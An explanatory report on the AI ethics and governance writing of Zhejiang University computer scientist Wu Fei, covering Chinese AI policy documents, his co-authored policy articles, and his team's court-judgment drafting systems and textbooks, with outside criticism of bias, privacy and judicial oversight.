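# Wu Fei's writing and public statements on AI ethics and governance

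## Who Wu Fei is and what he has published on AI and society

Wu Fei (吴飞, born October 1973) is a Chinese computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He works on machine learning, writes AI textbooks widely used in Chinese schools and universities, and has advised the Chinese government on AI research and teaching. A small part of his published work covers ethics and governance, and he co-wrote most of that part.

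### Posts and advisory roles

Zhejiang University described Wu Fei's government work in a 2021 nomination form for a teaching award. From August 2018 to December 2020 he headed the working group of the Education Ministry's expert group on AI innovation. He was also a "guideline expert" for New Generation AI, a large project within the state research programme Science and Technology Innovation 2030. Such guidelines list the topics on which teams may apply for funding, so the people who advise on them have some say in what research the state funds. Both roles are advisory, not regulatory.

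A year later, Zhejiang University's *Prof. WU Fei* (2022), a newsroom article marking another teaching award, introduced him as director of the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The university also wrote that he had "participated in and witnessed" many of China's strategic plans for AI, but it named no plan and described no task he had carried out for one. The article therefore doesn't show that he helped draft national policy.

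It is unclear whether he still directs the institute. In a 2026 account of his research team, Zhejiang University called him dean of the undergraduate school and a member of the panel that assesses intelligence science as a degree subject for the State Council, China's cabinet. The university did not mention the institute. He may still hold the post, since short biographies often omit titles, but he can safely be called its director only as of 2022.

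The same account helps explain the odd mix of subjects in his record. His team builds AI models for education, the courts and scientific computing. It grew out of a group that two older computer scientists at the university, Pan Yunhe and Zhuang Yueting, began training in about 2000. Pan also connects Wu to national policy.

### The Chinese documents behind his texts

Wu and his co-authors write for readers who know a handful of Chinese policy documents. Several of the documents have nearly the same name, but they differ greatly in how binding they are.

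The oldest idea in the set is AI 2.0. Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the state, gave this name to what they saw as a new stage of AI. The term has no legal standing, but they used it in the advice that preceded the national plan of 2017.

The New Generation AI Development Plan sets out the State Council's aims for Chinese AI up to 2030. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021), in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, cite it as State Council document number 35 of 2017, dated 8 July. Such a plan sets goals for ministries and local governments but does not bind companies as a law does. Its phrase "new generation AI" recurs in the name of the research project that Wu advised, in a textbook series that Pan led with Wu's help, and in the titles of the ethics documents that followed. When the phrase appears in one of Wu's titles, it places the work within the state's programme but indicates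 little else about it.

The first of those ethics documents came from a national expert committee in June 2019. The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known below as the Governance Principles, consist of eight short paragraphs on

- harmony and human-friendliness
- fairness and justice
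- inclusion and sharing
- respect for privacy
- safety and controllability
- shared responsibility
- openness and collaboration
- agile governance, meaning that the people who govern AI keep adjusting their methods as it changes and study the risks of more advanced systems ahead of time.

Some of the committee's requests are specific enough to check a product against. It wanted people to be able to revoke permission to use their personal information, and users to be told about risks in advance. Much of the rest is aspirational, such as the request to remove prejudice from data and algorithms "as much as possible". Nearly every sentence uses the word "should", and the committee attached no penalties.

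Two years later the committee turned the principles into something closer to a code of conduct, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). It appears under the name National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, another translation of the same committee's Chinese name. The committee set six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. Its firmest demand is that people be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and shut a system down, and that humans carry the final responsibility for what it does. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation noted that the committee specified neither enforcement nor punishment. The committee issued both documents in its own name, so neither counts as a statement by Wu.

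Seven government departments, including the internet regulator and the Education Ministry, jointly issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Under the measures, providers must handle training data lawfully and respect other people's intellectual property. The lawyer Zeng Lin explained their legal weight to Zhong (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*. They are a departmental rule, which regulators can enforce and a judge may cite when deciding how much care a provider owed, but they are not a direct basis for deciding who owns a copyright or who has infringed it. Since September 2025, further rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

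Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still has no unified national AI law above that level. The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws, both published their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May, with an important difference in wording. The State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to research and draft legislation, and said it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed.

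Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended China's gradual approach to AI legislation in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He said China first makes narrow rules, for recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and writes a single AI law once it understands the technology and its uses well enough. He also noted that the legislature has already added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, again promised faster work on a comprehensive law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session in which it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted several laws, none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

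A draft AI law that carries Zhejiang University's name could be mistaken for Wu's work. The university's law school and three research institutes presented it on 24 September 2026, after cutting a first version from 174 articles to 99. In Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026), the law professor Sun Xiaoxia said it rests on the principle that regulators should ask whether a system's autonomy, the reliability of its judgement and the stakes of its task fit together. Sun had argued for this under his own name in June, in *中國人工智能立法* (2026). The drafters presume a high impact wherever AI touches education or the administration of justice, two of the fields Wu's team works in.

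Yang (2026) reported in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that a second version followed on 7 November, with more detailed rules on what an AI agent may do on a user's behalf. The idea is Sun's, and Red Star News did not mention Wu in its account of the project. Wu Yiquan, a member of Wu's research team, holds a post in the law school, but that is not evidence that Wu Fei took part.

### A second Professor Wu Fei

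Zhejiang University has another Professor Wu Fei, who writes his name with the same characters, 吴飞. He is a professor in and former dean of the College of Media and International Culture, and he studies journalism theory, digital journalism, and the ethics and law of communication. Some of the work on media and AI ethics under that name is his.

Both men hold Zhejiang University's "Qiushi" distinguished professorship, and both have served on national bodies that oversee degrees, one for journalism and the other for intelligence science, so it is hard to tell them apart by title. The university also lists the communication scholar as a joint professor in its school of cyber security and a research fellow of a national internet centre, which can make his affiliation look technical.

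Readers can tell the computer scientist from the communication scholar by checking college, co-authors and subject together. The computer scientist comes from the College of Computer Science and Technology, but many of his team now work in a School of Artificial Intelligence, so a paper listing that school could also be his. He usually works with Pan Yunhe, Zhuang Yueting and Kuang Kun, and his subjects are machine learning, software for courts and classrooms, and the teaching of AI. The communication scholar has written books on Western communication law, professionalism in journalism, and international communication.

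A single clue, such as an address, can be misleading. Wang Yongwei, who works on detecting AI-generated content, belongs to the computer scientist's team but also has a post in the media college. A paper on fake images by Wang and a "Wu Fei" could therefore list a media-college address and still come from the computing team. If the clues still conflict after checking all the co-authors, it is safest to leave the piece out of the computer scientist's record.

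### Own statements and joint statements

Even after identifying the right Wu Fei, it can be hard to tell which views in a joint article are his. In 2020 he and fourteen co-authors published an article on China's AI plan in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It shows what he was willing to put his name to, but not which of the fifteen supplied a given idea or whether Wu would have put it the same way alone. People who write an overview of national policy together also have a reason to keep to what all of them can accept, which tends to remove the opinions a reader would most like to find.

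A statement counts as Wu's own if he signed it alone or someone quotes him by name. It justifies writing "Wu thinks", but only about the subject he was discussing. In the 2022 newsroom article, Zhejiang University quoted him on how research and teaching benefit each other, which is evidence of his views on teaching but not on regulation. The university's press office published the quotes in English while celebrating his prize, though he had presumably spoken Chinese.

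His technical papers are co-written and narrower in scope. One from 2020 concerns software that drafts the "court's view", the part of a Chinese judgment in which the court explains why it supports or rejects a claim. The choice of problem gives some indication of what the team thought worth fixing, but a method for generating text is weak evidence of any one author's views on AI in the courts.

It is harder to tell how far Wu's textbooks express his own views. His main university textbook carries his name alone, so it counts as his own statement, though he mostly explains accepted material in it. He wrote his school textbook to a state curriculum, so the choice of topics was only partly his.

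| Year | Title | Venue | Kind | Own or joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (December) | *人工智能初步* (a first course in AI) | Zhejiang Education Press | Senior high school textbook | Credited to Wu, but written to a state curriculum; best weighed as joint |
| 2020 (May) | *人工智能导论：模型与算法* (Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms) | Higher Education Press | University textbook | Own |
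| 2020 | *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* | *Nature Machine Intelligence* | Policy article | Joint, fifteen authors |
| 2020 | *De-Biased Court's View Generation with Causality* | EMNLP, a conference on language technology | Technical paper | Joint |
| 2022 (September) | *Prof. WU Fei* | Zhejiang University newsroom | Profile with quotations | Own, in the quoted sentences only |

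The date of the university textbook is uncertain. Zhejiang University gave it as autumn 2019 in the newsroom article, but as May 2020 in the earlier nomination form, which also included the publisher's name. May 2020 is probably right because the form's entry is more exact.

Wu's two textbooks and the two papers from 2020 came out after the 2017 plan and the Governance Principles, but before the Ethical Norms and the 2023 interim measures. When Wu and his co-authors discussed governance in 2020, China had national AI principles but no rules specific to generative AI, so their writing from that year cannot be read as support for or criticism of the later rules.

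## Articles on China's AI plan and its ethical questions

*Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, which Wu Fei and fourteen co-authors published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2020, is his fullest text on AI policy. It lists ethics among the obstacles to the spread of AI in China, but it is mostly about the 2017 plan and the industry growing up around it. Wu's other joint articles from the same years examine in more detail what makes AI hard to trust, and the remedies they propose are almost all technical.

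### The 2020 article on the plan

According to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020), a news summary from the following month, the article has four parts: the plan itself, collaboration between universities, government and industry, the areas that deserve attention, and challenges and opportunities. The article describes a plan for turning big data into structured knowledge that helps people make decisions. The science ministry had already set up 15 national platforms for open innovation and intended to create about 20 experimental zones by 2023.

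*A Panorama of AI in China*, an account by the University of Science and Technology of China, where one of the authors studied, names some of the companies in charge of the platforms. Baidu was responsible for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The account also cites China's strength in face and speech recognition and its market of some 840 million internet users, and predicts that the country will be among the world's top centres of AI innovation by 2030.

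USTC reported that the authors saw ethical problems as one of the main obstacles to using AI widely in China, along with a shortage of skilled people and an immature industry. They reportedly thought it imperative to "standardize artificial intelligence ethics". "Standardize" is hard to interpret because the account is translated from Chinese, and the original may well have been 规范 (*guifan*), which can mean regulating something as well as setting norms for it. In either sense, the remedy sounds institutional, with somebody setting common rules and developers following them.

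Neither Synced nor USTC reported which ethical problems the authors had in mind or mentioned a law, regulator or technical method they preferred. The Synced and USTC accounts are good evidence that Wu was willing to call ethics an unsolved problem for Chinese AI, but they don't show what he thought about bias or privacy.

Calling ethics an obstacle to wide use also gives priority to that use and treats ethics as something to get past. This makes it hard to conclude that a particular use of AI shouldn't go ahead at all. But the wording is USTC's paraphrase, in a piece celebrating a graduate, so it supports only limited conclusions.

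Privacy and bias do get a full treatment in a survey that the article cites. Wu Wenjun, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, argued that ethical principles need "governance technology" before they have any effect on real products. (Wu Wenjun is a different person from Wu Fei.) By this they meant

- testing how a system behaves
- proving mathematically that it meets a specification
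- explaining its inner workings
- recording the history of its data and decisions so that an auditor can trace them.

They admitted that these tools were not ready for wide commercial use.

Wu Wenjun and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on a definition of fairness and that some definitions are incompatible. A lender, for example, could ignore race and gender, approve the same share of applicants from each group, or make sure that similar individuals get similar decisions. Tools can test a loan system against any one of these definitions, but somebody still has to choose which one applies. Wu Fei and his co-authors cited the survey, but whether they accepted this analysis is unknown.

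### Who was speaking

Synced reported that many of the authors had taken part in different stages of the 2017 plan, so some of them were assessing a policy they had worked on. It didn't name them, so Wu's own role is unclear. The acknowledgements also list projects of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose members advised on the plan.

Other authors came from companies, among them ByteDance, Meituan, the self-driving firm Momenta and CraiditX, which sells AI for risk management and marketing to financial institutions. CraiditX's chief executive, Zhu Mingjie, was a joint first author. Wu Wenjun and colleagues named automated lending among the fields where a biased algorithm could do harm, so strict rules on it might have cost Zhu's company money. There is no evidence that this shaped the passage on ethics, but it is a reason not to treat the passage as a disinterested assessment.

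USTC credited the AI Young Scientists Union with organising the article. Zhu and Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded the union in 2018 under the direction of a Shanghai government commission, and Pan Yunhe, the article's corresponding author, is one of the union's chairs. Zhu said he was proud to publish the paper "on behalf of the major players" in Chinese AI, which is a fair description, since the article is an account of the industry by its own members. Wu shared first authorship, so being listed first doesn't show that he wrote the part on ethics.

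### Knowledge as a cure for the black box

The hope of turning data into knowledge, expressed in the 2020 article, was already the subject of *Challenges and opportunities: from big data to knowledge in AI 2.0*, a 2017 paper by Zhuang Yueting, Wu, Chen and Pan. In 2018, Wu was first and corresponding author of a review, written with fifteen others, that explains part of the reasoning.

That review, *人工智能的回顾与展望* (a look back at AI and ahead to its prospects) by Wu Fei, Yang and colleagues (2018), starts with the weaknesses of deep learning. A deep network learns from labelled examples by adjusting its parameters until its output fits the labels. Wu Fei and colleagues compared deep learning to a black box. They wrote that it depends too heavily on labelled data, makes poor use of logic and prior knowledge, and adapts badly when its surroundings change. They added that attackers can fool it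 easily and that its results are hard to explain.

Systems that reason from knowledge, by contrast, reason well but are difficult to extend. Wu Fei and colleagues therefore wanted to combine the two approaches and add learning by trial and error, which can explore unfamiliar situations. One of their examples was the neural Turing machine, a network whose controller reads from and writes to a separate memory, so that the system can use more than its current input. They expected prior knowledge and closer attention to a network's intermediate layers to make models easier to interpret.

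If a program that reads X-rays worked partly from stated medical rules, a doctor could see which rule it had applied, and an altered image that broke a rule might trigger a warning. This would be useful for law as well as engineering, because an inspector can't hold anyone accountable for a decision that nobody can reconstruct.

But patients who distrust the program may be worried about who chose the rules, who pays if the program is wrong, and whether they can insist on a human doctor. Improving the model won't settle those questions. Even if the system is perfectly explainable, a hospital could use it without ever showing anyone the explanation.

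The 2018 review grew out of a forum that the National Natural Science Foundation of China held in Changsha in December 2017, and it ends with 19 research directions that Wu and his co-authors wanted the state to fund over the next five years. They range from brain-inspired chips and language understanding to quantum machine learning and smart factories. One direction, on AI in open and changing environments, includes making models easier for people to understand. None concerns ethics or law, but the forum was about basic theory and manufacturing, so the omission is only weak evidence of indifference.

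### Privacy without moving the data

Wu was the last of six authors on *The Next Breakthroughs of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhuang, Cai and colleagues, 2020), a short article in the journal *Engineering* on AI as an interdisciplinary field. The article was enthusiastic throughout about AI in space exploration, healthcare, new materials and the sea. It predicted that human health would "benefit immensely" from the growing volume of medical data but did not discuss patients' consent. It described underwater sensing as important to national defence but did not mention the risks of military AI.

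They came closest to discussing governance in a section on privacy. They saw that putting AI into practice was hampered by organisations holding their data separately and by rising demand for privacy, and they proposed federated learning to address both problems. Each organisation trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters or its gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust it. A security scheme prevents participants from reconstructing one another's data, and the joint model should perform almost as well as one trained on all the data in one place. A bank, a social network and an online shop could build a shared recommendation system this way without exchanging customer records.

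The section probably owes more to one of Wu's co-authors than to Wu. Qiang Yang co-wrote three of the five works cited in it.

Federated learning protects people only against the copying of their data from one organisation to another. It doesn't give them a say in whether anyone uses the data or what the finished model is for. Wu Wenjun and colleagues acknowledged that it appealed to companies partly because it let them join up scattered data legally after new privacy rules had made it harder to gather user data on their own servers.

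### What outside critics saw

Roberts, Cowls and colleagues at Oxford examined the same plan in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (2020). Their article went online on 17 June 2020, the same month as the one by Wu and his co-authors, so neither group was replying to the other. Like the Chinese authors, Roberts and colleagues considered the work on ethics unfinished, and they judged that China's efforts had got little further than high-level principles without implementation. They also described the plan as a "wish list" with strong incentives, from which companies and local governments could choose the technologies they liked.

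Roberts and colleagues went much further on the state. China's main privacy standard at the time was formally voluntary, but Baidu and Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies because of it. However, it contained exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests", and the courts were too weak to hold the government to a narrow reading of them. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the rules protected people as consumers but hardly at all as citizens. Their examples included the tracking of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and facial recognition surveillance in cities.

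In one of the medical cases that Roberts and colleagues describe, companies including WeDoctor agreed with local governments to give villagers free check-ups. The results went automatically into WeDoctor's cloud, linked to each person's identification number, without individual consent, and the company trained its diagnostic products on them. The technical answer, federated learning, could have kept the records at the clinic, but the villagers would still not have been asked for consent. Roberts and colleagues took the argument for sharing the data seriously, because rural China is short of doctors, sharing may do each person little harm, and many others could benefit. They still thought that such a system overrides individual rights too easily.

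Wu and his co-authors addressed jobs in only one sentence of their 2018 review. After citing the view that human behaviour had become the bottleneck in process manufacturing (steel, chemicals and the like), they wrote that smart manufacturing is "not simply machines replacing people" and promised all-round gains in perception, decision-making and execution. Roberts and colleagues reported an estimate that automation might displace 100 million manufacturing workers by 2030, about a fifth of the sector's jobs, although they also cited forecasts of a net rise in employment across the economy. The sentence in the review offers assurance about the purpose of smart manufacturing but no plan for the people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

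A year later, MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, made the sharpest objection to an approach built on cooperation between government and industry in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. It found that Chinese companies had published plenty of ethical principles but turned few of them into procedures. Megvii, a facial recognition company, was one of the few with an internal ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed members said that he had never joined. The government supports these companies, regulates them and is often a major customer, so they have good reasons to build what the security services want.

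MERICS reported that Alibaba, one of the platform companies in the 2020 article, had developed software able to pick out Uyghurs in images, and that iFlytek, another of those companies, had supplied speech recognition to help police monitor minority languages. Synced described China's strength in face and speech recognition only as an achievement, and neither Synced nor USTC said that Wu and his co-authors discussed policing. If the article doesn't discuss it, it leaves out the most serious ethical objection to the industry it describes.

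MERICS wrote for European policymakers and urged them to push back against Chinese surveillance technology, which may have affected its emphasis. But it also acknowledged that practice falls short of principles in other countries too, and it credited Chinese scholars with sincerely wanting to make AI beneficial.

It also stressed the role of the public, which is missing from the partnership of universities, government and industry. A visitor to a Hangzhou wildlife park sued over its compulsory face scans and won. In 2019 users of the face-swapping app ZAO protested about privacy and copyright, regulators demanded changes from its owner, and new rules on labelling such videos followed soon after. In both cases the pressure came from people who objected to a product, and neither better models nor agreed principles had prevented the dispute.

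### Whether later rules have narrowed the gap

According to Roberts and colleagues, the 2017 plan called for China to have initial ethical norms by 2020 and to write ethical standards into law by 2025. China met the first deadline with the Governance Principles. It met the second only in part, because it has enforceable rules for particular technologies but still has no general AI law.

The gap between principle and practice has probably become smaller for companies. Regulators could not enforce anything in the Governance Principles, but they can now enforce generative AI providers' duties on training data and labelling. How consistently they do so is a separate question.

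The objection about the state differs because the generative AI rules apply to providers and don't limit what the police may do. In 2021 MERICS expected China's draft personal information law to change little on this point. The law would apply to government bodies, but they could always invoke national security or the public interest.

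## Technical papers on AI in the courts

Wu Fei's research team has built AI software that helps Chinese judges run hearings and write judgments. The papers on this software mostly cover engineering, but they come closer to practical ethics than the policy articles do, because an error in a draft judgment could cause someone to lose a lawsuit.

### The trial system in Zhejiang

Zhejiang Higher People's Court, Zhejiang University and Alibaba jointly developed a "full-process intelligent trial system" for simple cases. *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's assistant, Xiaozhi, had helped seven courts in the province with disputes over bank loans and private loans.

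Before a hearing, Xiaozhi extracts names, sums and dates from the documents and gives the judge a report. During the hearing it transcribes speech, asks routine procedural questions, suggests questions about the facts and assesses the evidence. It then summarises what the parties disagree about, predicts the outcome and drafts a judgment for the judge to review. The system uses figures on similar types of evidence in past cases to estimate whether a piece of evidence is genuine and lawfully obtained. That is a reasonable first guess, but a genuine document of an often-forged type would initially be rated less likely to be genuine.

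The part that predicts outcomes combines machine learning with explicit knowledge, as Wu and his co-authors had recommended in their 2018 review. A neural network estimates whether the court will grant each claim, and hand-written legal rules then adjust the estimate. One rule lowers the estimated chances of a claim for interest if the rate is more than four times the market rate for one-year loans. On a set of 61,611 private loan cases, adding the rules slightly raised the overall F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.864 to 0.872. The rules may be more useful for explanation, since a judge can read them, though the network remains opaque.

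Wei and colleagues reported that hearings shrank from two or three hours to 20 or 30 minutes, and that judges could announce their decision in court in 90% of cases instead of 40%. They reported 96% accuracy for outcome prediction in practice, well above the scores in their own experiment, but didn't describe how they measured it. Bank loan cases took an average of 66 days in 2020, down from 98 in 2017, but there were no comparison courts, and the pandemic had moved many hearings online by then.

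Wu was the paper's last and corresponding author. According to its contributions note, he and two others "guided the research". Four colleagues drafted the text, so the wording on any particular point is probably theirs.

### Why a model learns to side with the plaintiff

The trial system drafts judgments using a method that Wu Yiquan, Kuang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *De-Biased Court's View Generation with Causality*. The paper deals with the "court's view", the explanatory part of a judgment. Wu Fei is the last of its nine authors and one of three corresponding authors.

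People tend to sue when they expect to win. In the team's data on private loans, the courts granted everything the plaintiff asked for in 76% of cases. A model that learns to imitate such judgments can do quite well by writing that the court supports the claim, whatever the facts.

In one example, a lender asks for the return of $29,500 plus interest. The court orders the borrower to repay the loan but refuses the interest because the evidence is insufficient. Wu Yiquan and colleagues counted a case as supported only if the court accepted every claim, so this one counts as unsupported. A model with the usual bias would tend to award both sums.

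They described the problem in terms of probability. Let $I$ be the input (the claim and the facts), $V$ the court's view, and $j$ the outcome, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. An ordinary model learns

$$P(V|I) = \sum_j P(V|I,j)\,P(j|I)$$

This is an average of the texts that would suit each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome seems in the case at hand. If supported cases dominate the training data, $P(j=1|I)$ gets close to 1 and the text for unsupported cases almost drops out. The proposed remedy is "backdoor adjustment", a technique from causal inference for removing the influence of a common cause:

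$$P(V|do(I)) = \sum_j P(V|I,j)\,P(j)$$

The weights no longer depend on the input, which is meant to break the link between the skewed data and the way the model reads a case. The software puts this into practice in four steps:

1. An encoder reads the claim and the facts, and gives more weight to the facts that bear on the claim.
2. A predictor estimates the probability that the court will support the claim.
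3. Two decoders, the parts that generate text, each write a court's view. One learns only from supported cases and the other only from unsupported ones, so the larger group can't drown out the smaller.
4. The system keeps the supportive draft if the predictor's estimate is above 0.5, and the other draft if it isn't.

The last step doesn't quite match the formula. $P(j)$ should be the same for every case, but the predictor's estimate depends on the claim and the facts. It has to, because a draft chosen by the odds across all cases would be no use to a judge. The improvement therefore probably comes more from training the decoders separately than from the causal adjustment as written.

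### What the tests found

The data set contained 66,904 private loan cases, whose outcomes were labelled by people with legal training. Wu Yiquan and colleagues used 80% of the cases for training and split the rest evenly between tuning and testing. They compared their system with a standard sequence-to-sequence model and with a pointer-generator network, which can copy words such as names from its input. They also tried the simpler method of repeating the unsupported cases until the training data was balanced, but this did not consistently improve the results.

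The new system's drafts were only slightly closer to the real judges' wording. It scored 50.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The pointer-generator network scored 48.8 and the sequence-to-sequence model scored 48.3.

The difference was much larger when people checked the decisions. Five annotators with legal backgrounds scored drafts for 500 cases, half of them unsupported, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pointer-generator network scored 3.34 on supported cases but only 1.78 on unsupported ones. The new system scored 3.52 and 3.24, closing most of that gap.

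The predictor also recognised 72.9% of unsupported cases, up from 44.3% for a version trained without the decoders. The paper gives more prominence to the F1 score for these cases, which rose from 49.8% to 76.9%, but the two versions may have been tested on different mixes of cases. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 80% of the full system's test cases were supported, compared with about 64% of the other version's. The share of unsupported cases recognised doesn't depend on this mix, so it is the safer comparison.

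Even the corrected predictor misjudged 27% of unsupported cases, compared with only 4% of supported ones. Its typical mistake is still to predict that the court will grant a claim that it in fact refused at least in part, which in a loan case disadvantages the borrower or guarantor.

Sorting cases into two groups also hides some errors. In another of the paper's examples, a lender wanted $30,000 back with interest of 2.4% a month. The court refused that rate but awarded overdue interest at 5.6% a year. The software's draft awarded no interest. Both results count as unsupported, so the prediction was correct even though the draft would have denied the lender the overdue interest.

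The facts in the data came from finished judgments, in which a judge had already decided what had happened. The tests therefore leave out fact-finding, which is often the hardest part of a trial. The labels are also the courts' own decisions, which may have been wrong. If judges had been too ready to believe lenders' paperwork, even a perfectly corrected model would repeat their mistakes.

Wu Yiquan and colleagues left gender and racial bias to later work, and suggested replacing words such as "he" and "she" with neutral ones before training. Other research suggests that this kind of bias needs separate attention. *When Large Language Models Meet Law*, a 2025 survey, cites a study that found gender and religious bias in language models' output on Indian Supreme Court cases. That study did not cover the Zhejiang software, but balancing wins and losses would not remove such a bias.

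The 2020 paper is good evidence that Wu's team took one measurable bias seriously and reduced it. It doesn't show what Wu thinks about regulating AI, or whether courts should use such a model at all, even a better-balanced one.

Outsiders would have had some trouble checking the results. The paper describes the data set as public, but according to the project's code page, *AC NLG*, the data was still awaiting approval and readers could request it by sending an email that stated their identity and purpose.

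### Later work with language models

The team's next papers used language models and moved into criminal law. In *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, Wu Yiquan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used small specialised models to propose possible charges and find a similar past case for each. A large model from OpenAI then compared the cases and chose a charge. On 1,698 recent cases, the combination picked the right charge 94% of the time, but the right range of prison terms only 44%.

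When the researchers also had the model explain its choices, its accuracy in predicting charges fell from 94% to 81%. They described the overall effect of explanations as a slight drop, which seems like an understatement. A court that wants reasons along with a prediction might have to accept more wrong predictions, and the reasons might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) returned to loan cases in *Enhancing Court View Generation with Knowledge Injection and Guidance*. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, definitions and keywords for four types of claim, and used a second model to steer the text towards the plaintiff's claims. Annotators gave the drafts 4.02 out of 5 for how well they fitted the claims, compared with 2.52 for the 2020 system. But Li and colleagues did not report results for supported and unsupported cases separately, so readers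 cannot tell whether the bias towards plaintiffs had come back.

Wu also co-wrote *From Graph to Word Bag* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), on distinguishing easily confused charges such as snatching and robbery, and a 2025 paper on predicting judgments.

The most recent model is LuWen, which Wu Yiquan, Liu and colleagues (2026) described in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, with Wu Fei as last author. They further trained an open Chinese model with seven billion parameters on legal texts and connected it to a library of laws and cases. In a test of reasoning about court decisions, it scored 53.7 out of 100, against 42.7 for GPT-3.5, but the test had only 40 cases. LuWen named the right criminal charge 31% of the time. The comparison models date from 2023, so the results don't show how LuWen compares with current models.

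One of those rivals scored zero on charges, which the researchers attributed to its evasive answers. That is a fair way to score a benchmark, but the report doesn't discuss whether a chatbot should tell people what crime they have committed. Zhejiang University has said that LuWen was used more than 130,000 times, but not who used it. If many of the users were members of the public, they had no judge to correct its mistakes.

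### What the judge is supposed to check

The ethics sections of the 2020, 2023 and 2024 papers all leave the decision to people. In 2020 Wu Yiquan and colleagues wrote that judges need to proofread each draft, which might contain a wrong decision or wrong reasons, and that the algorithm "should never 'replace' human judges". The 2023 paper describes its method as a source of suggestions that "will not be directly used in court so far". Li and colleagues wanted legal professionals to evaluate the output critically and warned that their method was not ready for direct real-world use. The LuWen report has no ethics statement.

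Such statements describe a method's status at publication and are not commitments about the future. The 2020 paper describes its method as "an algorithmic investigation", but the same method became part of the trial system. Neither paper reports a test for demographic bias.

The clearest exclusion is in the paper on the trial system, which Wei and colleagues had not extended to criminal cases. Guilt in those cases requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the system's predictions could be wrong and nobody could see how it reached them. The lower standard of proof in civil cases matters, but a borrower who loses because of an opaque prediction has much the same grounds as a criminal defendant to complain about the lack of reasons.

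None of the papers discusses whether the parties should know that software drafted the judgment, or who is responsible for an error the judge misses. They also do not mention a right to refuse the system, although the Ethical Norms of 2021 include one for AI services generally.

The best objection to using these tools in court is that they weaken the human check the ethics sections rely on. A judge who used to spend two or three hours on a hearing now spends half an hour and starts from a finished draft. If the decision departs from similar cases, the system warns the judge of "risks". Overruling the draft takes more time than approving it, and perhaps some courage.

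Wei and colleagues offered a partial reply. They considered the system suitable for simple cases and accepted that complex ones depend on a judge's experience and moral sense. However, a loan case can look simple on paper until the borrower says that someone forced him to sign. Wei and colleagues also wanted judges to give real-time feedback on the system's results, and they appealed to the principle of treating like cases alike. That principle gives the warnings a legitimate purpose, because an erratic judge can also harm the parties.

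The team added that no case had been revised or sent back for retrial. That is mildly reassuring, but some losing parties may not have thought an appeal worth the cost. A better test of human oversight would be how often judges rewrote a draft or went against a warning, but the team published no figures on either.

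## Textbooks, lectures and press comments

Wu Fei has said much more about teaching AI than about governing it, and most of the remarks that are certainly his come from interviews on education. The longest text on ethics that carries his name is a 2026 framework on what students, teachers and schools should and shouldn't do with AI.

### Ethics in the teaching texts

Wu's university textbook is about "models and algorithms", as its subtitle indicates. The syllabus of 人工智能引论, an introductory course he leads as part of a national reform of computing degrees, is a better guide to the place of ethics in his teaching. His colleague Chen Jingyuan (2023) presented the syllabus in a set of lecture slides, *人工智能及其交叉人才培养*. Forty teachers from 15 universities worked on the course. Ethics and safety account for three of its 52 core topics, at one class hour each, while machine learning, deep learning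 and reinforcement learning get seven apiece. None of the nine advanced topics concerns ethics.

Students spend the three hours on trustworthy AI, explainability, and how to attack and defend algorithms. Like the remedies in Wu's policy articles, these are mostly properties that an engineer can build into a system or test for. The outline does not include jobs, surveillance or legal responsibility. The team knew of a broader approach, because Chen also described a 2022 draft of the main American computing curriculum, whose drafters wanted to give more attention to AI's wide effects on society. Counting topics is a crude measure, though, because a lecturer can discuss an unfair loan model in an hour on machine learning.

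Other books in the textbook series, which Pan Yunhe leads and Wu serves as secretary, are devoted to ethics. Gu Tianlong of Jinan University wrote an introduction to AI ethics, and three Zhejiang University scholars are responsible for a volume on ethics and safety. Separate books let specialists treat the subject properly, but a student who buys only the book on algorithms may never open the others.

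Schools in Zhejiang and ten other provinces and cities use Wu's high-school book, *人工智能初步*. Its contents are weak evidence of his own views, because it belongs to the "selective compulsory" part of the information technology curriculum and shares even its title with a module in the national standard. According to Chen's slides, textbooks are "a matter of state authority". Zhejiang University reported in its 2022 profile that Wu believes textbooks should reflect the thinking of educators. He had more freedom to do this in the university book.

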